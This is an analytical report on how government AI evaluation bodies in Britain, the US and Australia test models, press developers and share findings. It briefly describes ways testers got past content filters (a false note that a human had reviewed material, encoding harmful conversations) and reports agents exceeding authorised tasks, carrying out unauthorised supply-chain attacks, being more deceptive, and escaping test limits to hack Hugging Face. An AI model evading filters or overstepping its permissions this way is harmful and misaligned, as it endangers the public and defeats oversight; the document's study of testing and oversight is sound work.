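UK AISI also spent several months in 2025 attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent the company more than a dozen reports. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies, and more training for its filters.

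Government testers attacked the filters that Anthropic uses to screen conversations for dangerous content. They found that they could get material past an early version of the filters by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched this flaw. Another attack encoded harmful conversations so that the filters did not recognise them. Anthropic responded by redesigning the structure of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, which is more valuable than a patch because it also protects against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

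Companies wrote most of these accounts and could choose which cases to describe. Still, the accounts are specific, and both companies admit to weaknesses they had no obvious reason to invent. The accounts are less useful for judging how quickly weaknesses get fixed, because only the ChatGPT Agent case includes a clear repair time.

Public statements about the total are vaguer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's annual report for 2025 to 2026, say UK AISI has identified "dozens of vulnerabilities" in pre-deployment evaluations. According to Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed "a large number" of vulnerabilities before release. A UK government press release from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, makes the weaker claim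 that developers fix vulnerabilities before their systems are "widely used", which could include fixes made after launch.

A count of "dozens" is hard to interpret because ten wordings of one jailbreak might count as one vulnerability or ten, and a trivial fault counts as much as a critical one. A more informative report would give the number at each level of severity, the share that developers fixed before release, and the share that testers confirmed. Fixing many vulnerabilities would still not make a model secure, since UK AISI has got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

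### Working with developers before the final test

To influence more than the safeguards of a nearly finished model, evaluation bodies also do research with developers.

UK AISI, for example, has an agreement with Google DeepMind. Announcing it for the company, Isaac and Larter wrote that Google DeepMind would share models, data and ideas, and that the two sides would publish joint reports. They named three subjects: how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, how AI affects jobs and the economy, and "socioaffective misalignment", when a model follows instructions correctly but still acts against a person's wellbeing. An example of such misalignment would be a chatbot that flatters a lonely user into talking for longer. Research on this could help with the emotional dependence that some teenagers develop.

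UK AISI has since announced a partnership with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience, and another with ElevenLabs on the security of AI voices. It also worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in training data to change how a model behaves. They found that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. Any developer can use such findings when it next gathers data, whereas a jailbreak report mainly helps one company with one model.

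Some joint work involves systems the public never sees. In July 2026 UK AISI described its attempts to defeat the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own AI agents. A better monitor can protect the company from several generations of models. In 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the institute also tested an unfinished version of the model for misaligned behaviour.

It is less clear how much UK AISI advises developers during training. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their top models. But AISI tells job applicants that it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches and supports the companies' safety decisions. These statements could both be true if developers discuss their general methods but keep their data and training recipes secret. Nearly all the published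 fixes concern safeguards, which suggests that the institute has had less influence on training.

UK AISI wants to extend its influence to the training stage. In October 2026 it published guidance on what the technology journalist Ryan Daws called gaps in the training and evaluation of frontier models (*AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, 2026). AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI progress has outpaced several practices companies use to manage risk, especially as risks now emerge during development. A company may run powerful agents on its own network for months before launch, and a test just before release comes too late to prevent harm from that use. The institute set out the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent, which could later inform formal standards. But it is "not seeking to mandate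 requirements", so developers can ignore the guidance.

American agencies published more specific advice in the same month. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) worked with the US evaluation centre to write *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies ask these organisations to monitor agents for unexpected activity, keep evidence, shut down unwanted activity, and confirm that their containment works before they restart. They also ask them to notify the government, which could alert officials to a problem during training, long before a developer would normally send them the model for testing.

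In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument about a system's risks, backed by evidence. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, though OpenAI calls matching their rigour an aspiration. UK AISI has worked on safety cases since 2024, so it could review a developer's argument while the developer can still change the training.

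Another option is to place outside evaluators inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes giving them access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. They would examine how the company monitors its agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned. The assessment would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Embedded evaluators would notice problems that a short external test could not reveal, but working every day beside the people they assess could make them reluctant to criticise. Quarterly publication would help, because outsiders could notice if the reports became bland.

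### The child sexual abuse material protocol

For CSAM, UK AISI has tried to influence the whole industry at once. On 17 December 2025 it published a safety protocol with the child safety organisation Thorn, after taking advice from companies and child protection groups. The protocol addresses developers of AI models and tools, as well as hosting platforms and other intermediaries that make models available to users.

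AISI and Thorn ask developers to build in protection from the start, following principles they call "safe-by-design". These are meant to make models harder to prompt into producing CSAM and harder to adapt for that purpose. A filter on a company's own website can stop a prompt, but it does nothing once somebody has downloaded the model and retrained it. To resist adaptation, a developer has to act earlier, for example by not putting pictures of children and pornography in the same training set.

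Hosting platforms distribute models but cannot change how developers trained them. The protocol therefore suggests monitoring, access controls and response procedures to help platforms identify and reduce misuse. A platform might limit the spread of models altered to make abuse images by checking new uploads for signs of such changes, requiring an account to download risky models, and removing them quickly after a report.

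AISI and Thorn acknowledge that important technical problems remain, including detecting CSAM reliably in training data and model output. Detection tools must recognise new images as well as known ones, and determine whether the person shown, who may not be real, looks like a child. Developers also cannot simply collect illegal images to train a better detector.

A made-up example shows why moderately good detection is not enough. Suppose a collection of one billion images contains 3,000 abuse images, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of lawful images. It misses 150 abuse images and flags about a million lawful ones. The developer can discard everything flagged, since that is only about a thousandth of the collection, but the 150 missed abuse images remain. Wrongly flagging lawful images is a bigger problem when the same detector checks output. If users make 10 million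 lawful images a day, the detector blocks 10,000 of them. Adjusting it to block fewer will usually let more abuse images through.

The protocol is also meant to guide companies on what to do when a test reveals a problem. This guidance will matter more once authorised testers can use the new legal defence to test for CSAM directly.

AISI hopes the protocol will become an industry baseline, but it named no adopters at publication, so it is unclear who follows it. In April 2024, several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Stability AI and the model-hosting site Civitai, committed to an earlier set of child safety principles from Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human. Their pledge shows some willingness to act, but it does not show that they have adopted the newer protocol. Platforms that profit from altered models are also the least likely to follow a voluntary protocol. AISI could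 make adoption easier to judge by publishing a list of the companies that have signed up and asking each to report what it has changed.

### When the developer disagrees

A developer may have good reasons to reject a finding. Its engineers may be unable to reproduce it, or may think the harmful answer contains only what an attacker could find in a textbook. They may accept that the fault is real but argue that the proposed filter would block thousands of legitimate users to stop very few criminals. The developer may also point out that an open-weight model already offers the same ability, though this argument is weaker if the developer's own model is more capable or easier to use.

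Some of these disputes are about facts, and more testing can settle them. A second government's evaluators could repeat the attack, or specialists could judge how dangerous an answer is without knowing which model wrote it. Testing cannot settle disputes about how much risk is acceptable, but both sides can leave less to argue about by agreeing before the tests which results would justify a delay.

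If the government body and the company still disagree, the company decides. OpenAI used this power cautiously in September 2026, when, according to Reuters, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI acted on its own tests, so the case is little evidence of whether a government body could persuade a reluctant company to do the same.

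If a company released a model over its testers' objections, outsiders would struggle to find out, because developers and evaluation bodies keep most of their pre-release discussions private.

An evaluation body that can't persuade a company to fix a problem still has three ways to press it. The quickest is publication. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, UK AISI released its findings six days later, and The New York Times reported that security experts cited them widely. Customers, insurers and investors can act on a public warning even when the government cannot. But publication does little to protect people if it comes after an open-weight release, and testers have to leave out details that would help attackers. The company may also respond by withholding its next model from the evaluation body.

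The second is to refer the matter to a regulator, which is useful only if the regulator has the power to act. Ofcom can investigate platforms that spread illegal images, and a data protection authority can investigate the misuse of personal data. No British regulator has a general power to stop the release of a model that helps people build weapons or break into networks. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists a "power to stop" among the gaps in Britain's approach, along with safety evidence before release and independent verification of companies' claims.

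The third is advice to ministers. On 29 November 2026, UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Downing Street published it. The directors warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, with "evidence that this is accelerating development" (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). They added that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

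Few technical bodies get such a quick hearing from a head of government, but the passages that became public were about the whole industry, not a particular model. If the institute warned against a release, ministers could call the company, criticise it publicly or start work on a law, but none of these would necessarily stop the launch.

### Pressure to soften reports

All three ways of applying pressure are risky for a body that needs the developer's consent to test its next model. Testers might describe a serious weakness as an "area for improvement", leave out the developer's name, or delay a report until the developer has released a newer version. Staff who want to keep a useful relationship could do this without being told to, or even noticing, and outsiders would struggle to tell tact from self-censorship.

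The New York Times reported that UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Its Frontier AI Trends Report also leaves models unnamed, which protects the developer with the weakest safeguards from being identified. Security can justify withholding attack details, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the name of a company that has had months to fix the fault.

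UK AISI's record in 2026 is better than these incentives would suggest. In August it published a report on cyber tests in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations. The institute examined 122 test runs and found 19 cases, spread across 10 runs, in which an agent went beyond what the test allowed. It attributed 17 cases to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The report embarrassed both the institute and two companies it depends on.

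Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from British testers soon after that report. The White House's testing policy is a better explanation than retaliation, and no public evidence beyond the timing connects the two events.

UK AISI continued to publish unwelcome findings, and its timing suggests that it was not mainly trying to please developers. On 28 September, while its access to new American models was interrupted, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In such an attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people rely on. On 23 October, less than two weeks after access resumed, it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted this kind of attack during the July tests.

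These cases cannot show what the institute chose to leave out. They also all concern the behaviour of AI agents, which the companies themselves publish a lot about. A harder test of the institute's independence would be to report publicly, when a model launches, that a named company had refused to fix a serious fault.

Rules agreed in advance would make such a report easier to publish. An access agreement could let the developer correct factual errors and remove dangerous details within a fixed number of days, but give it no say over the conclusions. The evaluation body could publish a short summary for every model it tests, so that no developer could treat publication as a punishment. It could also disclose any changes the developer requested and say which it accepted.

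## Sharing findings with regulators, ministers and other governments

An evaluation body reports to its own government as well as to developers, and officials want different things from the same test. Suppose testers find that an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, breaks into a simulated hospital network in four of ten runs. The developer plans to launch the model in nine days and says its filters will block such attacks. The body might write up this finding in four ways.

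| Reader | What the body might send |
|---|---|
| Minister | Two pages of judgement: how much the model would help a criminal gang, how sure the testers are, and what the minister could still do in nine days |
| Regulator responsible for hospitals or their data | The version tested, the methods, dates and results, in enough detail to question the company or warn hospitals |
| Security agency | Full records of all ten runs, including the flaws the model exploited |
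| Public | At launch, the model's name, what testers tried, what happened, and whether anyone has confirmed that the filters work |

### What testers have to hold back

Developers give testers access to unreleased models on the understanding that the testers will protect their trade secrets. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. Under British freedom of information law, a public body does not have to release material it received in confidence if the company that supplied it could sue over the disclosure.

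Confidentiality is a particular problem for regulators. A company facing a fine is normally entitled to see the evidence and answer it, so a regulator can't easily rely on a report that it has to keep secret. The regulator can instead treat the report as a tip and use its own powers to demand the same information from the company. This takes longer, but the regulator can then use the evidence.

Classification restricts who can read a finding. If testers use classified information to judge a model's advice on pathogens, only people with security clearance can see their reasoning, and many regulators employ few such people. Ministers can read the full report but can't repeat it in Parliament. Testers can write a second version without the classified material, but its readers have to trust the conclusion without seeing the full reasoning.

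The risk of misuse mostly limits what testers can tell the public. They can usually publish the details of a jailbreak once the developer has fixed the fault, but they may never be able to do so for an open-weight model.

### Central expertise in Australia, Britain and the United States

The Australian government wants existing regulators to handle AI in their own fields, so the regulators for consumer law, medicines, workplace safety and online safety all need to understand the same models. Charlton described the Australian AISI as a "central expert capability" that identifies risks and builds a shared understanding of them across government. It works closely with regulators but is not one. Regulators can therefore draw on one team instead of competing for scarce engineers.

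Australia's AI Safety Institute also works with the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber security, and with the wider intelligence community. The National AI Centre, a separate government body, turns the institute's findings into practical guidance for businesses and the public.

This arrangement depends on cooperation, so regulators don't appear to have a right to an answer by a particular date. The institute has a small budget and will probably have to make some regulators wait. It also can't pass on information it hasn't received. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, quoted by Muncaster, said it took months for anyone to detect and disclose that an OpenAI agent had got into Australia's Medicare portal.

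Britain also relies on existing regulators, but UK AISI has closer links to ministers and security agencies. It shares its criminal misuse team with the Home Office. In October 2026 the government said that the institute, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the department for digital policy would work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents. The following month, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the Prime Minister, which could regularly discuss the institute's findings. British regulators have not been promised comparable technical support, even though UK AISI has far more money and staff than its Australian counterpart.

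In the United States, many of the officials who need the findings help to produce them through the TRAINS Taskforce. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2024 with members from defence, energy, homeland security and health agencies. A weapons specialist on the taskforce can take a result straight back to their own department. The Federal Trade Commission, which has since investigated companion chatbots, was not an original member. The White House has also reportedly asked the centre for informal briefings, which are quick but may leave little record for Congress to examine.

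### Following one child-safety finding through the British system

Suppose UK AISI tests an image-editing model three weeks before launch. It finds that the model will digitally undress adult volunteers in photographs on request, and that it often mistakes 12-year-olds for adults in ordinary family photographs used with permission. Together, these faults suggest that people could use the model to make child sexual abuse images. The testers can't check this directly because ministers do not appear to have made the regulations needed to bring the testing defence into effect.

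After telling the developer, UK AISI informs the **Home Office**. It needs no special legal power, since both are part of central government, but its promises to the developer may limit how widely officials can circulate the details. The Home Office can press the company to fix the model, but has no power to order a fix or delay the launch. It can also cite the case as a reason to finish the regulations.

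**Ofcom** enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which applies to services that people use, so Ofcom can do little before a model's launch except prepare. After launch, its powers depend on the product. If the model is part of a social network, as Grok was, Ofcom can demand information, investigate, and fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If the model is a standalone tool, it may fall outside the duties on illegal content until ministers use their new power to extend those duties.

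UK AISI may not hear what happens after it shares findings with Ofcom, because the Communications Act 2003 generally prevents Ofcom from disclosing information about a business without that business's consent. The exceptions include criminal investigations and disclosures that help Ofcom do its own work, so Ofcom could share some details if it wanted the institute's advice.

The **police** need to suspect a crime before they investigate, and having weak safeguards is not a crime. The new image-generator offence will cover only tools made or adapted to produce abuse images. But a user who makes an illegal image with the model commits an offence under the Protection of Children Act 1978, and UK AISI could then help investigators understand how the safeguards failed. The Crime and Courts Act 2013 lets anyone give the National Crime Agency information for its work, even if they owe somebody else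 a duty of confidence, so UK AISI could share its results with the agency without the developer's consent.

The **Internet Watch Foundation** can search for images that users say they made with the tool. A legal defence covers its analysts when they handle abuse images to prevent or detect crime, and prosecutors and police have agreed how it applies. When the analysts find an illegal image, they can create a digital fingerprint of it and ask the host to remove it. They would learn from UK AISI's finding which tool to watch for, but would get no images to fingerprint. The foundation is a charity with no right to confidential test results, so the institute would have to send a careful summary or get the developer's permission.

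The developer could therefore launch the model unchanged even though four organisations knew about the fault. The legal powers to force a change apply only once the service is in use or somebody has committed a crime.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

UK AISI's warning about the whole industry, a four-page letter of 29 November (AI Security Institute, 2026), became public much faster, within a day. Burnham read two passages to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, and Downing Street published the whole letter that afternoon.

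The directors called it "highly uncertain" how far companies' use of AI to build new models would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They also believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

Later accounts of the letter left out some of this caution. After reading the first passage, Burnham added that the prospect of recursive self-improvement seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed those words to the institute, but the transcript Byrne published shows they were Burnham's own. Burnham's office then described the world as "approaching a dangerous tipping point". The letter is public, so readers can compare these statements with what the directors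 wrote.

Publishing advice can also make it less frank. Officials usually advise ministers in private so that they can be blunt, and directors who expect publication may avoid criticising a company they depend on for access. A public letter suits a general warning about the industry, but an objection to one company's launch would also need a private version with the evidence a minister would want before confronting the company.

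Burnham set out four principles alongside the letter, as a starting point for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027:

- People must keep control of AI, which means being able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers must be open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, possibly by working inside the companies.
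- AI should serve the public good, and developers should keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

The letter is unlikely to have been the only source of the principles, because only a day separated the two. Burnham also credited conversations with AI company leaders and other governments. Committee member Liam Byrne pointed out that a parliamentary report published two weeks earlier contained many of the same ideas. The letter may have mattered more as technical support for a position that ministers were already developing.

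The principles have no legal force. Byrne asked whether companies would accept them, noting that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. Burnham replied that even people in the leading laboratories were worried about the pace of development and wanted governments to intervene. The Prime Minister's Office said UK AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham hopes to turn the principles into an agreement called the Manchester Compact during the British presidency.

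### The encryption weaknesses

Two days after the letter became public, the US government issued a warning about encryption that gave a conclusion but almost none of the evidence for it. Encryption protects bank logins, private messages and much else by relying on mathematical problems that are too hard for an attacker to solve.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI later said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

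Private talks between AI labs, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI began in the summer, according to *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), which summarizes an Axios report. The labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Google also took part to a lesser extent.

On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies told the public that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography "currently in use", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported the call the same day. Three days later, the two developers confirmed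 that they had found the weaknesses.

Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's NCSC had already heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. On 3 December the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid". He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". The Prime Minister's office also agreed with the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

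The briefing went from one security agency to another through a channel that existed long before either country had an AI institute. It gave British officials enough information to reassure the public, but the NSA still controlled what they could explain. None of the public accounts describes UK AISI as involved.

The two agencies gave different practical advice because they were addressing different people. The NSA was mainly addressing people who run secret and military networks, while the NCSC advises organisations across Britain. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the most important systems should switch by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said those dates "aren't optional", but added that people should not worry about their bank accounts and that criminals were unlikely to be able to exploit the weakness.

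### Secrecy against publication

The agencies had good reason to withhold the method. A company can usually patch a software flaw within weeks, and researchers can then publish the details fairly safely. Nobody can patch a flaw in the mathematics behind an encryption system, so organisations have to replace the system, which can take years. During that time, a published method would help anyone trying to read their data. Even naming the algorithm would show hostile governments where to look for the flaw.

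But people may respond badly if they know that something is wrong but not what it is. Anthropic had published unrelated research on a theoretical attack against post-quantum encryption two days before the American warning, so it was unclear at first whether the two were connected. Whitehouse had to explain that they were "not in the same ballpark". Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they advised businesses to move quickly to the new algorithms.

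*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), a privacy and security researcher's critique of the disclosure, argues that panic makes a major upgrade more expensive to manage. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and wants NIST, which owns the civilian standards, to speak for the government instead of the NSA. This makes sense because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so outsiders can't be sure whether it is keeping a weakness secret to protect the public or to use it. The US has a formal procedure for weighing such choices, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but Soghoian thinks it is biased.

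Briefing independent cryptographers would be a sensible compromise. They could confirm the finding, check whether the official advice was proportionate, and tell businesses what to replace first, without publishing the attack. But each person who knows the details makes a leak more likely, and the experts would still have to leave some questions unanswered.

Secrecy also helps only for a limited time, since other researchers may find the same weaknesses. Axios reported that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, but did not establish whether all of them did. Soghoian, citing Reuters, describes a shutdown that the NSA has already imposed, along with proposed rules for future work. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that such testing gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

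According to the same Axios report, the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays their release. The administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back several models, under what Axios co-founder Jim VandeHei compared to a secret regulatory regime. The Next Web, which published Constantin's summary, had not verified this. If it is true, the US government can already stop some releases in practice, even though its evaluation centre has no power to do so. Customers and allied governments would have no way to tell whether officials had blocked a model for a good reason or let a dangerous one through.

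### Agreements between institutes

In May 2026, Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes. According to Charlton, the agreements give the Australian AISI access to shared testing methods, expertise and intelligence on the risks of advanced AI. The methods are the most useful of these to a new institute, because Australian staff can now adapt some of UK AISI's tests instead of building their own.

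Evaluation bodies can share methods much more easily than results. The results of a British test of an unreleased model may contain the developer's secrets, and the developer may have agreed to show the model only to Britain. Intelligence partners also normally need permission from the country that supplied a secret before passing it on, so Britain would normally need American permission to forward an American briefing to Australia. Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States already exchange secret intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The institutes' agreements may therefore add most on subjects outside national security, such as how to test whether a chatbot is safe for children.

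Burnham has since offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries. This could help governments without their own testers, though the institute would have to find time for the work between model launches.

The international network of evaluation bodies avoids some of these obstacles by testing models that anyone can obtain. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes an exercise in which members examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. Australia did not yet have an institute, so it drew on researchers from CSIRO, a university and three private or non-profit groups.

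The network tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Telugu and English. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get past safeguards. An AI model and human reviewers both assessed the answers. The work suited a joint exercise because no single institute is likely to employ reviewers in all ten languages.

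The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. So did the reliability of the AI judge compared with human reviewers, so an institute that relies on automated scoring could miss failures in some languages. The participants also concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to the local culture and that human reviewers need clearer instructions.

If the prompts were spread evenly, each language had about 600, or 120 for each kind of harm. Even with no failures in 120 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.5%. The exercise was therefore better suited to finding large differences between languages than to showing that a model was safe in any one of them. Its lessons about translation and scoring should be useful for other models, including closed ones that an institute can test only under a confidential agreement.

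## Judging whether such a body makes models safer

To judge whether an evaluation body makes models safer, people can count tests run, faults found, faults fixed before release, and harm avoided. Avoiding harm is the purpose, but there is far less evidence about it than about the number of tests.

A body knows how many tests it has run, but it could double that number by making each test shorter. The number of faults it finds is harder to interpret, because a rise could mean that models have got worse or that testers have got better. To count fixes, the body needs the developer to explain what it changed and to leave time for a retest. British ministers have said that developers fixed a large number of faults before release, but have not published a total.

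Nobody can observe the harm a fix prevents, because that requires knowing what would have happened without it. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters a year try a jailbreak that works 40% of the time, and a fix cuts this to 4%. The number who get help from the model falls from 400 to 40. If three-quarters of the other 360 get the same help from an open-weight model, the fix has kept only 90 from getting help. If a third of those 90 would have managed the fraud without AI, the fix has prevented 60 frauds. And if the developer would have found and fixed the fault itself three months later, the government testers prevented only about 15 of those.

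A retest can establish the 4%, but the other figures are guesses. They could be too pessimistic, because a developer that redesigns a filter may also protect its later models.

### What would count as proof

The most direct evidence comes from attacking the same model before and after a fix, using the same methods. Even then, the improvement may not be due to the evaluators, because developers often change several things at once shortly before launch and may have been improving their safeguards anyway. UK AISI reported a roughly 40-fold increase in the time needed to defeat biological safeguards, but this compares two different models, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to government testers rather than the developers' own plans.

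Developers could help show whether an evaluation body makes models safer by giving its testers a sealed list of known faults, which both sides open after the testers report. If a developer's list has 40 faults and the testers find 20, 10 of which are on the list, then half of the testers' findings were new to the developer.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both teams missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Here it gives a total of 40 × 20 ÷ 10 = 80 faults. The two teams found 50 between them, so about 30 remain. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, but both teams are likely to find the easy ones.

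Comparing tested models with untested ones is harder because developers choose whether to take part. Those that do are mostly large companies with their own safety teams, so their models might be safer even without government testing. Their models also attract more attackers, which could make them look less safe.

The interruption to UK AISI's access in autumn 2026 allows a fairer comparison, because it happened for political reasons rather than because a developer was careless. The institute could now attack Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic appears to have withheld from it, and compare the faults it finds with those left in models it tested before launch. American agencies may have tested both models, though, in which case the comparison would mainly measure what testing by a second government adds.

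Two models are also far too few to show whether testing reduces incidents. Suppose half of untested models cause a serious incident within six months, and government testing halves that share. Researchers would need about 58 models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. UK AISI's first Trends Report covered just over 30 systems.

Incidents after release can show what testing missed, provided investigators establish what went wrong. An incident is evidence of a weak test only if the body tested for the fault and missed it. In other cases, the body may never have tested the model, may have tested it for something else, or may have found the fault and failed to persuade the developer to fix it.

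Several of the best-known incidents of summer 2026 happened during testing, so a check just before public release would have come too late. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test limits by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that agents in the incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI had worked for hours or days with little or no human involvement.

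National totals are even harder to interpret. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The increase could mean that safeguards on tested models are failing, that attackers are using open-weight models, or that victims have become better at recognising AI's role. It might also have been larger without the safeguards.

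An evaluation body can also be useful without making any model safer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set up the British institute partly so that progress in AI would not surprise the country. Outsiders can judge how well the institute anticipates progress by comparing its dated forecasts with what happened. Its record is mixed. It recognised early that models were quickly getting better at hacking, but they then improved faster than it had estimated.

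### What outsiders have concluded

British parliamentarians have mostly praised UK AISI and criticised the system around it. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called its work "invaluable". It also warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. These gaps are good reasons to strengthen the law, but they do not measure how much safer the institute has made any model.

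Narayan, a minister, told Reuters that the government would consider a law forcing companies to test before deployment if necessary, but did not want to end up "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to IT Pro's *Reports*.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) makes the broader criticism that many British regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but no single body coordinates them, and that large developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their models. The committee called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. UK AISI's defenders can reply that ministers never meant a security research body to protect privacy or equality, but this also means that a good result from the institute is not evidence that a model respects those rights.

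No national auditor appears to have published a study of whether any of the three bodies reduces harm. An auditor would be well placed to try, because it can usually read confidential government records and publish totals without revealing attack methods or company secrets.

Praise for the British body is also weak evidence about the others. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) described it as the only well-resourced institute of its kind.

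In October 2026, Taylor asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has been highly effective but should rely less on access to models before release, which it can no longer take for granted. They want it to support Britain's private AI testing industry, for example by helping to set requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify those firms. They also want more research on how to verify claims about AI and trace the actions of AI agents.

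Narayan has also argued for more than testing. *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reports the minister's view that the risks have grown and countries need to build their defences. Better defences would help against models that no government has tested, including open-weight ones.

The institute's advice is valuable partly because its staff have worked with models that few outsiders have seen. If the institute moved away from early testing, its staff could lose that experience, and it would have less to offer private testing firms and other governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also accept that supporting an industry would go beyond the institute's present remit. It would be safer to keep early tests and add work after release, especially on harms to children that appear only in finished products.

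In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026) questions whether the Australian AISI can do its job with A$29.4 million over four years (reported elsewhere as A$29.9 million). Weatherall compares this budget with about A$460 million for the UK AISI in Britain's 2025 spending review, A$11 million a year in Singapore, and A$50 million over five years in Canada. Speakers and participants at Australia's AI Safety Forum strongly supported a much larger budget.

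If each specialist costs A$250,000 a year with overheads, the Australian budget would pay for 29 people, with nothing left for computing. Testing a model costs the same whatever the country's population, so the fact that Australia spends about as much per head of population as Canada does little to justify the budget.

A better defence is that Australia does not need to repeat everything Britain does. It can adapt British tests and concentrate on chatbots and image tools, which testers can often examine through ordinary accounts. Kate Conroy, who leads the institute, has said it will address both immediate harms and frontier risks, with attention to the most marginalised people. The budget looks too small to do both well. The institute is not Australia's only protection, however, because Parliament has since passed the digital duty of care that Weatherall also called for.

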